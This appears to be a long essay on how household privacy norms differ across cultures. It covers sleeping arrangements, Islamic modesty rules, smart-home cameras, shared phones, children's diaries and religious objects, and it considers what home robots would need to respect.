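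The anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues looked for a way to separate the effects of such values from those of limited space. As he recalls in Items & Issues (2000), they began by recording who slept where on one night in 160 families in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in Odisha, India. They found no standard pattern. In one family, the father shared a sleeping space with his six-year-old daughter, and the mother shared one with a four-year-old son and a three-year-old daughter. In another, the father slept alone, while the mother shared a space with two daughters, aged 14 and eight, and a three-year-old son.

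The researchers then asked people in Odisha and in Hyde Park, a Chicago neighbourhood, where the members of an imaginary family should sleep. *Multi-kids Family Sleeping Arrangements and Cultural Values Among Contemporary Chinese Generations' Parenting* (Chen, 2022) describes the task. The family has a father, a mother, sons aged 15, 11 and eight, and daughters aged 14 and three. Participants chose the best and the least acceptable arrangement for a home with one room, then two, and so on up to seven. There are 877 ways to divide seven people into groups if it doesn't matter which group gets which room. Of these, one uses a single room, 63 use two, 301 use three, 350 use four, 140 use five, 21 use six, and one uses seven.

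The researchers inferred from these choices which principles people were applying. People in Odisha applied four: avoiding incest, protecting the vulnerable, guarding the chastity of unmarried girls, and respecting people of higher status. The Chicago families also avoided incest, but their other principles were the "sacred couple", which gives husband and wife a room to themselves, and the autonomy of each child. *Who sleeps by whom revisited* (Shweder, Jensen and Goldstein, 1995) argues that a family expresses its community's moral ideals and puts them into practice by deciding who sleeps beside whom.

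The principles conflict when rooms are scarce. Suppose a couple has a 15-year-old son, a 14-year-old daughter and three younger children, and avoiding incest means no male and female over 13 may share a room unless they are married to each other. With two rooms, the daughter cannot sleep with her father or older brother, so those two must take the other room. The mother cannot share with her older son, so she must join her daughter. Only the three youngest children can sleep in either room, which leaves eight of the 63 ways to divide the family between two rooms, and the couple sleep apart in all eight. They can sleep together if there is a third room, but the family needs six rooms if every child is to have the autonomy of a separate room.

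Families also value extra rooms differently. By the Chicago principles, a spare room is a chance to give the three-year-old her own space, whereas in Odisha, moving her there would be seen as leaving a vulnerable child alone at night.

Chen repeated the task with 24 parents from private schools in Beijing and Zhengzhou, all only children who had, or planned to have, larger families. With two rooms, half put the mother with the daughters and the father with the sons. With three rooms, all 24 kept the couple together, but 14 put at least one child in the couple's room. With four rooms, eight separated the couple again, usually so that each could sleep beside a young child. Lack of space can't explain this separation, because the same people had kept the couple together with three rooms. However, the sample is tiny and well-off, and people may follow their ideals more closely when arranging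 an imaginary family than when arranging their own.

A "bedroom" may therefore be a couple's private room, a child's own room, a place where a mother looks after three children through the night, or a room where everyone sleeps and eats. A husband and wife may want different kinds. Takaji Okubo, writing for Asia Research News, suggests asking each newlywed separately to choose a sleeping arrangement, and expects friction if their answers differ.

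### Space, money or culture?

Shweder warned that researchers should rule out lack of space before explaining sleeping patterns by culture. Climate also matters. In a survey of 136 societies cited by Fatherly, the anthropologist John Whiting found that couples tended to sleep together where winter temperatures fell below 50°F (10°C) and more often slept apart in warmer places.

Income alone does not explain why so many young children in Japan sleep with their parents. *Cosleeping in context* (1999) reports interviews with 56 Japanese and 61 white American parents of children aged six months to four years, all from middle-class, two-parent homes. In Japan, 59% of the children shared a bed or sleeping place with their parents at least three times a week, compared with 15% in the United States. The families were of similar social class, but the Japanese and American homes may have differed in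 size.

Comparisons over time are more persuasive. Japan grew far richer after the 1950s, yet children did not move out of their parents' rooms. Among couples who married between 1950 and 1954, 2.6% recalled that their children had slept in a separate room. The figure never rose above 4% in later groups, and it was zero among couples who married in the early 1990s. Shimizu and colleagues expected room sharing to have declined when they analysed posts by 51 mothers on Japanese parenting forums in 2008 and 2009, but it was as common as it had been in the 1960s.

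Many of the mothers who slept near their babies expressed values that did not fit the practice, such as a wish for more independence. A robot meant to learn by watching could accurately record that a mother sleeps beside her child every night and still be wrong about what she would prefer. The posts are 17 years old and come from mothers who chose to discuss the subject, so they are weak evidence about Japanese families in 2026.

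Parents' explanations suggest that values matter too. Morelli, Rogoff and colleagues interviewed 14 highland Maya families and 18 middle-class American ones for *Cultural Variation in Infants' Sleeping Arrangements*. All the Maya children slept in their mothers' beds into toddlerhood, and their parents said they valued closeness. Most of the American babies slept near their mothers at first and moved to another room at three to six months, which their parents said trained them to be independent. The groups differed too much in wealth and housing for the comparison to isolate the effect of culture, but both sets of parents gave moral reasons for what they did.

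National averages hide large differences within a country. Shimizu and colleagues cite research in rural Kentucky in which 71% of children between two months and two years slept with a parent, far more than was usual in the United States at the time. American habits have also changed, with the share of infants who usually shared a bed rising from 5.5% in 1993 to 12.8% in 2000. Chinese households averaged 2.62 people in the 2020 census, nearly half a person fewer than ten years earlier, so many families no longer face the crowding assumed in Shweder's task.

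Space probably limits the options a family has, and the family chooses among them according to its values. A family with more money then buys more of the kind of separation it already cares about. For example, a Qatari family may build a second entrance, while an English family may add a bedroom.

### What a robot's map would need

A typical robot vacuum's map divides the home into rooms, which the owner can name and mark as open or closed. That is not enough information for a machine that can enter rooms, look around, handle things and repeat what it hears. For example, a couple might live in a small Japanese flat, with two rooms and a kitchen, with their 14-year-old daughter and three-year-old son. The daughter has the room with a solid door, and everyone else uses the tatami room, which has a sliding screen.

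| Hour | Who is in the tatami room | What the robot has to do | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The parents and the boy, asleep | Collect laundry, on a timer the father set | Wait until they are up |
| 09:00 | Nobody, and the bedding is in the cupboard | Vacuum, because the mother asked | Go in |
| 14:00 | The mother and a neighbour | Look for the father's keys, because he asked from his office | Ask the mother first |
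| 17:00 | The daughter, changing her clothes | Fetch a toy for her brother | Stay outside and tell him to wait |
| 19:30 | The whole family, at dinner | Bring bowls, because the mother asked | Go in |
| 23:00 | The parents and the boy, asleep | Wake the mother, because the daughter is ill | Call from the screen, and go in if nobody answers |

The room has the same label all day, but the right response changes with who is inside, the hour and who is asking, and at 23:00 also with the reason for the request. Another family might answer differently at any point in the table. For example, a husband and wife who share everything might see no need for the robot to check with her before it looks for his keys.

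The household could not write all this down case by case, because three rooms, six periods of the day, 16 possible combinations of the four residents in a room and four people who might ask make 1,152 cases, not counting visitors. The sleeping studies suggest a shorter method. A few principles accounted for most of the choices in 160 very different families in Odisha, but applying them required knowing each person's age and sex and how they were related. A robot's map would need similar facts about the residents, which are more sensitive than the positions of furniture.

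A home robot's routes also affect privacy. In a Qatari house, a robot that carries coffee from the kitchen to the men's majlis and then returns to the women's sitting room links two spaces that the builder deliberately separated. If its camera is streaming to a male remote operator, he has in effect entered the family's part of the house.

The robot also has to find out who is in a room before it enters. If it slides back the screen and uses its camera to check whether the daughter is changing, it has already intruded, and listening at the screen is intrusive too. It could knock and wait, as a person would, but a sleeping child won't answer. The family could also agree on a signal, like the low partition across a doorway in Justlahuaca, and teach the robot to recognise it from outside.

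## Who may see an undressed or unveiled body at home?

A woman sitting at her kitchen table with loose hair and bare arms is fully dressed by the standards of most American homes. In a home where women wear hijab, the head covering and modest clothing that many Muslims regard as a religious duty, she can sit like that with her father or sister, but she is exposed if her husband's brother walks in. To tell whether it is intruding, a robot therefore has to consider who can see her, including anyone looking through its cameras, as well as how much skin is visible.

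### Mahram and non-mahram

In Islamic law, a mahram is a relative one may never marry, and a woman need not veil in front of her mahrams. A non-mahram man may be a stranger or a cousin who visits every week. The *Fatwa on limits of modesty between adopted children and adoptive family members* from Muis, Singapore's Islamic council, quotes the Qur'anic verse listing the people to whom a woman may show her adornments. They include her husband, father, father-in-law, sons, stepsons, brothers and nephews, as well as other women, young children, and male attendants who feel no desire for women.

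Religious authorities agree on the general rules but differ on the details. The table draws on *Islamic Laws*, a book of rulings by Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, a leading Shia cleric in Iraq; the website About Islam; and *Ruling on observing hijab in front of a Christian servant* (2002), from the conservative Sunni site IslamQA.info.

| Who can see her | What a woman may leave uncovered |
|---|---|
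| Her husband | Her whole body |
| Her father or brother | Hair, neck, shoulders and feet (About Islam); everything except her private parts, if nobody looks for pleasure (*Islamic Laws*) |
| Her cousin or her husband's brother | Face and hands |
| A non-Muslim woman | Hair, in the opinion IslamQA.info prefers; other scholars require hijab |

Al-Sistani also tells women not to look at an unrelated man's body, except the parts men usually leave uncovered, such as the head, hands and feet.

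A robot could not work out these relationships from faces. Adoption does not make a child a mahram, for example, but breastfeeding can. Muis requires at least five feeds before the child is two. It also lets adoptive families rely on Islamic law's looser covering rules for people who are constantly moving around the same house. One adoptive mother may therefore go bareheaded in front of her teenage son while another covers her hair. The Federal Territories Mufti's Office in Malaysia counts a female convert's non-Muslim brother as a mahram, so she can still unveil in front of him. Many Muslim women do not wear hijab at all.

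The rules also depend on the time of day. Under another verse in the Singapore fatwa, slaves and children may come and go freely for most of the day but must ask permission before the dawn prayer, at the midday rest and after the late evening prayer. A robot could follow such a timetable more easily than it could learn who is related to whom, although prayer times change with the seasons and some families nap later in the afternoon.

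### Baths and saunas

Nudity is ordinary in some homes, but even there it depends on who is present. Japanese parents commonly share a bath with their young children, and adults who bathe together speak of *hadaka no tsukiai*, or "naked companionship". For public baths, Japan's health ministry in 2020 lowered the age at which boys and girls should stop bathing together from about ten to about seven. Finland has roughly three million saunas for fewer than six million people, many of them in private homes. Families often go in naked together, while among friends, men and women may take turns.

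A Finnish man who sits naked beside his father-in-law and a Saudi woman who covers her hair in front of her brother-in-law follow different rules, but both know who can see them. In the sauna, the other people are also undressed, and nobody is recording. A robot that brought in the towels would change both conditions. A family's ease with nudity is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a camera in the bathroom.

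### Saudi families and their cameras

*Smart Spaces, Private Lives* (Alsiyat, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of how modesty rules apply to cameras at home. The researchers first interviewed 20 people in Saudi Arabia and 20 in the United States who had used smart-home devices. Privacy tensions in the Saudi homes seemed to need further study, so they interviewed 15 more Saudis, each from a different household, and asked more directly about religion, family and conflict.

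The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. They worked in batches of five to seven interviews, labelled the transcripts line by line, and revised their questions as patterns emerged. They then grouped more than 200 initial labels into broader themes. The four participants they asked said the interpretation matched their experience.

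Researchers concluded that Saudi families often treat a camera as if it were a non-mahram man. One woman was afraid to go undressed where there were cameras. Another said her husband wanted nobody to see her without her hijab and abaya, a loose outer robe, whether in person or on camera. A third person felt uncomfortable around the house even though there were no cameras in the bedrooms. Men worried less about being seen. "Who cares if someone sees me?" one asked. But he had taken down his outdoor cameras because he didn't want to film his neighbour's mother or daughters.

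Few of these families gave up cameras. They used them to check on toddlers and nannies, and one man searched the recordings for things he had lost. They adapted by keeping cameras out of bedrooms or the part of the house where a grandmother stayed, or by narrowing a camera's view. Some covered cameras with fabric, and one woman turned hers to the wall when visitors came.

People also got used to the cameras, which could expose them later. One participant described a wife who forgot about a camera, and her husband overheard her talking to someone else. The incident exposed only a conversation, but a woman who forgets a camera may also leave her scarf off in front of it. Another participant, who had permission to use her absent sister's camera, opened it to check on the children and saw "a private matter". A walking robot is harder to forget than a ceiling camera, but perhaps not after it has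 stood on its charger all evening.

It is less clear that these people thought of the camera itself as a man. The woman who was afraid to go without dressing explained that she didn't know who had access to the images in the cloud, so she feared a person at the other end. If she is typical, a camera that sends nothing out of the house should trouble these people much less. But local processing will not help if the camera alone makes them feel watched by a stranger. A developer would need to know which is true, and the interviews do not settle it.

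The study also does not measure how Saudis and Americans differ. Alsiyat and colleagues acknowledge this, since they selected participants by country and did not measure their cultural values. The comparison to a non-mahram man comes from the 15 later interviews, which included no Americans. In the first round, one American had no concerns about cameras at home, another felt they left no privacy, and a third avoided the ones that alerted her mother. Household size also differed, from two to five people in the American homes and from three to 14 in the Saudi ones. All 15 later participants had a university degree and 14 had a housekeeper, so the findings may not describe poorer Saudi homes. All the cameras were fixed or ordinary household devices, and none could follow a person around the home.

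### What kind of observer is a robot?

If a home robot carries laundry past a woman who has taken off her scarf, its cameras capture her image. Which norms are at stake depends on where that image goes.

If a chip in the robot processes the image and immediately deletes it, no man sees the woman. Al-Sistani's rulings concern men and women who look, not machines. The Qur'an makes exceptions for attendants without desire and for people who constantly move around the house. The Singapore committee applied these exceptions to adopted children, and its reasoning was about people, although a robot is similar in that it feels no desire and moves around all day. *Financing the Development of Artificial Intelligence Maid* (Sitiris, Busari and colleagues, 2023) examines robot maids under Islamic law, including who is liable for damage, whether marketers might get the data, and whether a robot built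 to look like a woman could tempt a male owner. It does not address whether a woman must veil in front of a robot, and it notes that some scholars still consider the whole subject hypothetical.

A woman may not want a robot present while she is undressed or unveiled, even if she has no religious objection. One of the Saudi women disliked feeling watched "even though no one is doing anything wrong". Residents also cannot easily check whether images stay inside a robot that has its own mobile connection, such as NEO. Even a robot that saves no pictures could tell a woman's brother-in-law that she is getting changed.

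A camera may also fail to count as an observer when a household wants it to. A husband asked whether he could sit in the living room with the nanny while his wife was out, since a camera let his wife watch them live on her phone. In *Can Two Opposite Genders Remain in the Same Room*, Patel replied that they would still be in seclusion, which Islamic law forbids for an unrelated man and woman. He said that the camera would not stop improper thoughts and that the wife could not keep checking. By that reasoning, a robot in the room would probably not serve as a chaperone either, even though a woman might have to cover herself because of its camera.

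Cloud storage lets more people look at a robot's images later, and the clerics' concerns about these viewers differ from those of the Saudi interviewees. Iran's late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ruled in *Replies to Inquiries About the Practical Laws of Islam* that looking at a picture of a woman is not the same as looking at the woman herself. He allowed a man to look at a picture unless he felt lust or feared temptation, or the picture showed a Muslim woman he knew. He also let a man develop and print photographs of women he did not know, which is similar to the work of a contractor who labels a robot's images. Al-Sistani likewise tells a man not to look at more than the face and hands in a photo of a woman he knows if she normally observes hijab. The interviewee who worried about the cloud feared people she did not know, but under these rules a brother-in-law with the password is a bigger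 problem than an unknown engineer abroad.

Neither ruling permits nude footage, and Khamenei forbade obscene pictures outright. Other authorities are stricter about ordinary pictures. IslamQA.info forbids letting anyone photograph women with uncovered faces or transmit the pictures. An-Najah National University (2021), in the West Bank, told a student that she could show her face on camera in an online class if she wore hijab and no make-up. A robot that sends video of a woman cooking in hijab with her face uncovered would be acceptable under An-Najah's opinion but not under IslamQA.info's.

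A male remote operator sees a live image. Khamenei told viewers, as an obligatory precaution, not to watch unrelated women on live television, but permitted recorded programmes if they watched without bad intentions. If the same distinction applies to a robot's video feed, the operator's live view is worse than a recording, whereas privacy engineers tend to treat a live view that nobody saves as the milder option. Al-Sistani forbids looking at someone's private parts through glass, in a mirror or in clear water, so he would be unlikely to excuse an operator for looking through a camera.

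Some authorities allow men to watch such cameras under certain conditions. The answer to *Can male Muslim administrators watch surveillance footage in a female-only school?* permits security cameras where girls may be uncovered, provided the school ensures that the men on its staff are responsible and God-fearing. A family that never meets its robot's operator cannot judge that person's character the way a school can at least try to by interviewing its administrators.

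Blurring the image helps only if it hides the parts that should be covered. According to one account, 1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't wish to appear, while The Jerusalem Post describes blurring whole figures. The difference would matter a great deal in a home that observes hijab, because face blurring hides what most of these authorities let a woman show and leaves her hair and body visible.

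Warning people in advance would also help. Alsiyat and colleagues suggest alerting people as they approach a working camera so that they can adjust their clothing. A robot brings the camera to them, so it would have to announce that an operator was about to connect and then give them time to cover. It would have to do this even if the owner had approved the connection in an app, because his approval does not tell his wife that she needs her scarf.

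A female operator removes the most obvious objection for many Muslim women. The objection remains for those who follow the stricter opinion about non-Muslim women, unless the operator is Muslim, and a female operator creates a new problem if the husband comes out of the shower in a towel. She also does little for the women's privacy if the company records her shift and a male supervisor reviews the recording. Other households may object to any stranger, and a couple who would be equally embarrassed to be seen by a man or a woman need the operator to disconnect.

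### When seeing the body is the task

A robot that helps someone wash or use the toilet can't stay out of the bathroom. Human carers face the same problem, and al-Sistani's rulings deal with it. Someone who has to wash another person's private parts must wear a glove or similar covering, unless they are husband and wife. An unrelated man may treat a woman if he is better placed to do so, but he must not look if touch is enough, or touch if looking is enough. When he has to see a patient's private parts, he should use a mirror unless looking directly is quicker or the only way.

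These rules limit looking and touching to what the task requires, and an engineer could apply the same principle to patients of any religion. For example, a robot might wash someone's back with its colour camera off, using pressure sensors and a rough depth image.

The research suggests that people who need help with their bodies are more willing to accept it from a robot. *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels* reports that the 197 older participants who could manage by themselves preferred a human to a robot for every kind of personal care. Those who were partly or fully dependent had a weaker preference for humans, or leaned towards robots, for bathing, dressing, shaving and brushing their teeth. Dependence explained between 7% and 52% of the variation in answers, according to the task.

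One likely reason is that the two groups were making different comparisons. A robot would reduce privacy for someone who still washes alone, but might increase it for someone already washed by a carer. In *A robotic shower system*, people who had lost physical abilities thought technology was better than a human carer for something as intimate as showering. They also liked being able to choose when and how long to shower. Participants in *Does Humanness Matter?* suggested that older men might find a robot less embarrassing than a female carer, and mentioned an older woman's discomfort with a young male carer. Some older people and carers interviewed for *Informing existing technology acceptance models* also imagined that a robot's help with hygiene might cause less shame.

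*Care-receivers with physical disabilities’ perceptions on having humanoid assistive robots as assistants* points out that satisfaction with existing care may matter too. A person with a rushed or unpleasant carer may prefer a robot without liking robots much. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* cites earlier evidence against robots in this role, from studies in which people welcomed robots that fetched things or gave reminders but showed little enthusiasm for those that touched them.

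Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants* (2014) reported a reader poll from October of that year. Almost half the respondents wanted a bathing robot to work without human supervision, mainly because they found it uncomfortable to bathe in front of a carer. Another 39% wanted to share control with the robot, 13% wanted it to work by itself under human supervision, and 4% wanted it to have no autonomy. The poll is weak evidence about the people who would need such a robot. Robohub gave no sample size, its readers follow robotics, and it asked how much autonomy they would accept, not whether they wanted the robot at all.

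Safety concerns can favor a human helper even where privacy might favor a robot. In *Towards human-centered AI and robotics to reduce hospital falls*, participants designed robots to help nurses take patients to the toilet, and none of the designs replaced the nurse. One participant thought some patients might prefer a robot for privacy, but the others worried that it would malfunction or fail to stop when a patient said "ow".

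A remote operator could watch for signs of pain, but then another person would see the patient naked, which many of these people hoped a robot would prevent. A man who buys a bathing robot so that his daughter won't have to wash him needs to know, before he first uses it, whether an operator can connect and what the operator would see.

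## Which papers, phones and religious objects may be read, touched or moved?

A woman who hears a robot coming can put on her scarf, but she can't cover a letter she left in another room. Custom protects many things in a home, including phones, diaries, holy books and the shelf where a family prays. Relatives may pick up some of these but not read them. Others are displayed openly, but hardly anyone may touch them.

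### Phones that relatives expect to open

In some countries, families routinely share a phone. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which Google, the maker of Android, asked 2,000 consumers in each of eight countries the same questions. In India, 73% of smartphone users shared a phone with someone in their household, compared with 40% in Kenya, 39% in Nigeria, 31% in Brazil, 30% in Indonesia, 9% in Germany and 8% in Japan.

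Kleidermacher and colleagues class Kenya and Nigeria as less developed than India, so they suspect that culture affects sharing as well as income does. This explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on one outlying country, and household size could explain some of the gap. Sharing is also unequal within India. IFMR LEAD cites a 2023 report in which 77% of shared-device users were women, and adds that women are more often the borrowers.

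*Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) describes how women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh kept things private on phones that relatives borrowed and checked. The women locked the phone or individual apps, deleted single messages or whole histories, used private modes, and kept some activities off the phone. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common each tactic is.

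Some of these tactics are visible, so a husband who finds a locked app knows that there is something behind the lock. Phones can hold a separate account for each user, but people in South Asia tend to avoid these accounts, partly because logging out before handing the phone to a relative suggests distrust. *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff* (Ahmed, Haque and colleagues, 2019) presents an app designed to get around this problem, which earlier research in Bangladesh had described.

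The app, Nirapod (Bengali for "safe"), is a photo gallery with two passwords. One opens only the photos the owner is willing to show, and the other opens all of them. Both passwords work on the same login screen, and the two galleries look nearly identical, so a relative who knows the first password has little reason to suspect a second.

Twenty-one people in Dhaka used Nirapod for three weeks. Most used the secret account more than the shared one, and participants said they felt sure their private photos were safe when they handed over their phones. They had trouble remembering two passwords and worried about typing the secret one by mistake in front of somebody, though nobody did. Women were often under more pressure to show what was on their phones, particularly to husbands, boyfriends and parents. Ahmed and colleagues recruited partly through universities and their own contacts, and the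 app was in English, so we can learn little from the trial about poorer or rural families. A relative with technical skill could also have found the encrypted files.

More recent studies in Pakistan suggest that people draw these lines differently even within one group. Naveed, Naveed and colleagues (2022) interviewed 40 people with limited literacy and found that men and women differed markedly in how they understood privacy, and that religious belief strongly influenced both groups' views. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes workshops for a chatbot about menstrual health. Some women had their own phones, while others shared one, usually with their mothers. In some families everyone knew the password. One woman protected her phone from strangers but not from relatives, and another, who shared a phone, used an app lock to keep some things private.

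Couples who each own a phone may never discuss the rules. *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms* (Amirkhani, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people about current or past relationships. Many deliberately avoided the subject, which the researchers call "privacy silence". Some thought privacy unnecessary between partners, some assumed that the other would respect unspoken limits, and some feared a quarrel. One said, "I'd rather not go there and keep things peaceful." They still had a clear sense of what was sensitive, with financial data near the top and streaming accounts near the bottom, though the order shifted as a relationship developed.

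A home robot could defeat these tactics without opening a phone, because it may see a woman type her second password and remember what was on the screen. If her husband asks what she was looking at, and the robot refuses to answer only when there is something to hide, the refusal will tell him that she is hiding something. Like Nirapod's login screen, a safer robot would respond the same way every time, for instance by saying that it doesn't report what people do on their phones.

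The personal profiles that the American families wanted on the Temi robot could also cause trouble. In a home where relatives already take logging out of a phone as an accusation, a wife who locks her robot profile may have to explain why.

### A child's diary

Unlike a suspicious husband, parents who read a child's diary can justify it by their duty to keep the child safe. Chinese law still limits them. Article 63 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Protection of Minors* (2020), in China Daily's English text, bars any organisation or individual from opening or consulting a minor's letters, diaries, e-mails or other online communications.

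Article 63 has three exceptions. Parents may open these things for a child without legal capacity, which under China's Civil Code generally means a child under eight. Officials may inspect them for national security or a criminal investigation. The third exception covers emergencies that threaten the child's own safety. The first exception would be pointless if the article did not bind parents, so a mother who reads her healthy 12-year-old's diary out of curiosity is breaking the law. The April 2024 version of the law, translated in *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Protection of Minors* (Sabio, 2024), still includes Article 63.

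Article 71 of the same law requires parents to supervise their children's internet use, install protective software and limit time online. A parent can obey both articles by setting a screen limit and a filter without reading any messages, but worried parents can easily overlook the difference between supervising internet use and reading messages.

Chinese practice openly departs from the law. When the city of Chongqing adopted its own ban on parents' snooping in 2010, Radio Free Asia's *Chongqing Bans Parent Snooping* reported parents saying they might find it hard to obey. NDTV reported that nearly 42% of about 2,500 respondents to an online survey did not welcome the rule. A rule that relies on children to report their parents will also rarely lead to a case. One 11-year-old boy told NDTV that he wouldn't call the police if he caught his parents, because he knew they wanted to protect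 him.

Some parents have gone beyond reading and watched their children through cameras. Sixth Tone reported that one father used a camera to supervise his son's studies and asked him, "How much privacy do you have?" In the same report, an 11-year-old said that his mother had put a camera on his bookshelf. Such parents would probably see a mobile robot with a camera as a convenience.

In an undated poll of nearly 2,000 Chinese schoolchildren reported by the Shanghai outlet SHINE, about 26% of high school students said they could not tolerate their parents secretly reading their mail or text messages, compared with 12% of primary pupils. *Digital boundaries*, a study of college students on the messaging service WeChat, explains that complete honesty with one's parents is an important sign of filial piety, but it also describes young people who hide part of their accounts from their parents.

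In two surveys from 2016, many American parents said they checked their children's devices. THE Journal's *Parents Admit to Social Media Spying on Their Teen and Tween Children* (2016) reports a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, in which 67% of parents said that monitoring their children's media use mattered more than respecting the children's privacy, and 41% said they checked their children's devices and accounts always or most of the time. In Pew Research Center's *Parents, Teens and Digital Monitoring* (2016), nearly half of parents said they had looked through a teenager's phone history. Both surveys are ten years old and covered devices but not diaries. They can't be used to rank the United States against China, because the Chinese polls used different questions and surveyed different groups. But they make it hard to argue that reading a child's messages is a uniquely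 Chinese habit.

A teacher interviewed in Indonesia for *Privacy rights versus surveillance, challenges of sex education in the digital age* complained that pupils lock their phones and "know the law that says we can't look". Taiwan's Social and Family Affairs Administration has published a lesson for younger primary pupils about a little bear whose parents read his secret diary. The pupils discuss why the parents did it, then invent a spell to stop them.

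A robot that tidies a bedroom will eventually find a diary lying open. A person can choose to close it without reading, but the robot's cameras capture the whole page at once, and its AI model may be able to turn the handwriting into searchable text. A sensible default would let the robot close the diary and leave it where it was, but not extract the text, keep the image or answer questions about the contents. Article 63 also covers organisations, so if a company's staff reviewed the image in China, the company might be in breach as well as the parent who asked for it.

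The emergency exception is harder to program. A robot that never reads diaries will miss a suicide plan even on an open page, but one that reads every diary just in case will intrude on far more children than it helps. The exception seems to be meant for someone who already has reason to fear for a child, and it gives only weak support to routine screening.

### Holy books and household altars

Families worry about someone reading a diary, whereas a Muslim family may be glad for anyone to read its Qur'an but still care very much who picks it up and where they put it down. The table gives common teachings and customs for six kinds of religious object. Families vary widely in how closely they follow these, and many who own such objects follow none of them.

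| Object | Is being seen a concern? | Touched or moved? | Placed low? | Approached in an impure state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the Qur'an | Rarely | Yes, without ritual washing | Yes | Yes |
| Hindu household shrine | Sometimes, and some have doors or a curtain | Yes | Yes | Yes, often in the kitchen too |
| Buddhist altar in Japan | Rarely | Yes, especially the tablets of the dead | Somewhat | Less often |
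| Shinto shelf in Japan | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes, above all after a death |
| Jewish holy books and Sabbath objects | Rarely | Yes, for some objects on the Sabbath | Yes, for holy books | Yes, for example in a bathroom |
| Orthodox Christian icon corner | Rarely | Yes, unless in veneration | Yes | In some families |

Most schools of Islamic law require Muslims to wash ritually before they touch a copy of the Qur'an. Shia jurists commonly apply this rule to the writing itself, so the cover matters less. Families often keep the book on a high shelf and avoid putting anything on top of it. The washing rule concerns human hands, so a robot can neither follow nor break it. One household might see the robot's hand as a tool, while another might be appalled to see it lift the Qur'an just after emptying the bin. Rules about placement are much easier to program, because the robot can always put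 the book on top of a pile and never on the floor.

A Hindu shrine may be a shelf, a cabinet or a small room, sometimes in or next to the kitchen. Stricter families bathe before worship, leave their shoes outside, and set aside food for the deity before anyone tastes it. A robot that follows every instruction about the shrine itself could still offend by coming in straight from the bathroom, or by carrying the offering in a hand that has just scraped someone's plate.

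Purity rules can also make a person's routine reveal something private. In some Hindu families, women stay away from the shrine, and occasionally the kitchen, while they are menstruating. If a daughter-in-law lights the lamp every morning and then stops for four days, a robot that keeps track of routines could work out why. It should not explain this to her father-in-law when he asks about the lamp, and it would be even worse for the robot to ask her whether she is pure enough to come in.

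In Japan, a death in the family affects Buddhist and Shinto household altars differently. A Buddhist altar usually contains a sacred image and tablets bearing the names of dead relatives, to whom the family offers rice and incense. Some families also have a Shinto shelf for the gods, fixed high on a wall. People prefer not to walk above it, so a family with neighbours upstairs may stick a piece of paper with the character for "cloud" on the ceiling. After a death, families customarily cover the Shinto shelf with white paper and stop the offerings there until mourning ends, because Shinto associates death with impurity. Offerings for the dead continue in the Buddhist rites. A robot with a standing order to put out fresh rice at both altars would break the Shinto custom while the family was grieving.

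Eastern Orthodox Christians often hang icons in a corner, preferably on the east side of a room, with a small oil lamp in front. The family wants people to see the icons, and believers kiss them. Touching an icon is therefore not offensive in itself, but a robot would cause offence by wiping one with the cloth it had used on the sink.

A robot clearing a table may also mistake a torn page of scripture or a dried palm leaf from a church service for rubbish and throw it away. Jews traditionally bury worn-out texts that contain the name of God. Many Muslims bury or burn old copies of the Qur'an, and many Orthodox Christians bury or burn old blessed objects.

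### Machines on the Sabbath

Some religious limits apply to the machine itself. From shortly before sunset on Friday until after sunset on Saturday, Orthodox Jews do not switch electrical devices on or off. For *Sabbath Day Home Automation* (2007), Woodruff, Augustin and Foucault visited 20 observant households around New York and San Francisco in 2005 and 2006 and interviewed 29 people. Nine homes used ordinary timers, six used X10, which sends commands through the house wiring, and five had an expensive system built for Orthodox families. In one house with eleven bedrooms, that system sent about 5,500 signals to 175 devices over a three-day holiday.

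Many rabbis accept timers on the Sabbath but reject motion sensors. The hallway light may be identical in both cases, but the ruling depends on who caused it and when. A person sets the timer before the Sabbath, and it then runs without them. As a participant called Nathan said of his water urn, "It doesn't have to keep the Sabbath, we do." Someone who walks past a motion sensor, however, turns on the light themselves. One family had taken the bulb out of the refrigerator for the same reason.

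People in the study valued being unable to change things once the Sabbath had begun. When a light went off at an awkward moment, the ideal was to accept it calmly. Some found meaning in it. One man was exercising late when his light went off, and he decided that the developer who had programmed his system was probably right and that he should stop.

Woodruff and colleagues recruited people who had already chosen automation, some of them through the developer of the expensive system, so the participants' satisfaction doesn't show how Orthodox Jews generally regard automation. The homes are also from twenty years ago. The reasoning about timers and sensors is more useful for robots than the participants' satisfaction.

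On the Sabbath, a robot that sets the table at six because someone told it to on Friday morning works much like a timer. If it turns its head or moves aside when a child walks by, the child has set off an electrical machine. A question such as "Shall I clear the plates?" is a bigger problem, because answering it would operate the robot. A robot whose AI model decides what to do next falls somewhere between these cases, and observant families would probably want a rabbi's opinion before buying one.

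Switching the robot off before sunset avoids most of this, provided it stops somewhere out of the way. One participant, Leah, described a laptop as *muktzah*, something people do not touch on the Sabbath. If a family treats its robot the same way, a NEO that stops in the dining-room doorway may have to stay there until Saturday night. *Muktzah* also affects how a working robot should handle other objects. A family that lets the robot polish the Sabbath candlesticks on Thursday may want them left where they are on Saturday.

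### Visible but untouchable

Many technical privacy protections hide information by blurring faces, encrypting files or deleting recordings, but they don't stop a robot from mishandling a sacred object. A robot dusting a Shinto shelf while the family is out might lift down the little shrine, leave it on the floor beside the slippers, and delete every image within a minute. The grandmother who came home to it would still feel that the robot had done something terrible, even though nobody had learned anything about the family and any visitor could have seen the shrine from the sofa.

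A rule based on secrecy can also be too restrictive. If the robot treats everything it may not touch as confidential, it will refuse to show a guest the icon corner that the family set up for guests to see. By contrast, the robot may carry a diary to a shelf but must not read it. The robot therefore needs separate rules for reading, touching and moving each object, including the conditions under which each action is allowed and where it may put the object down.

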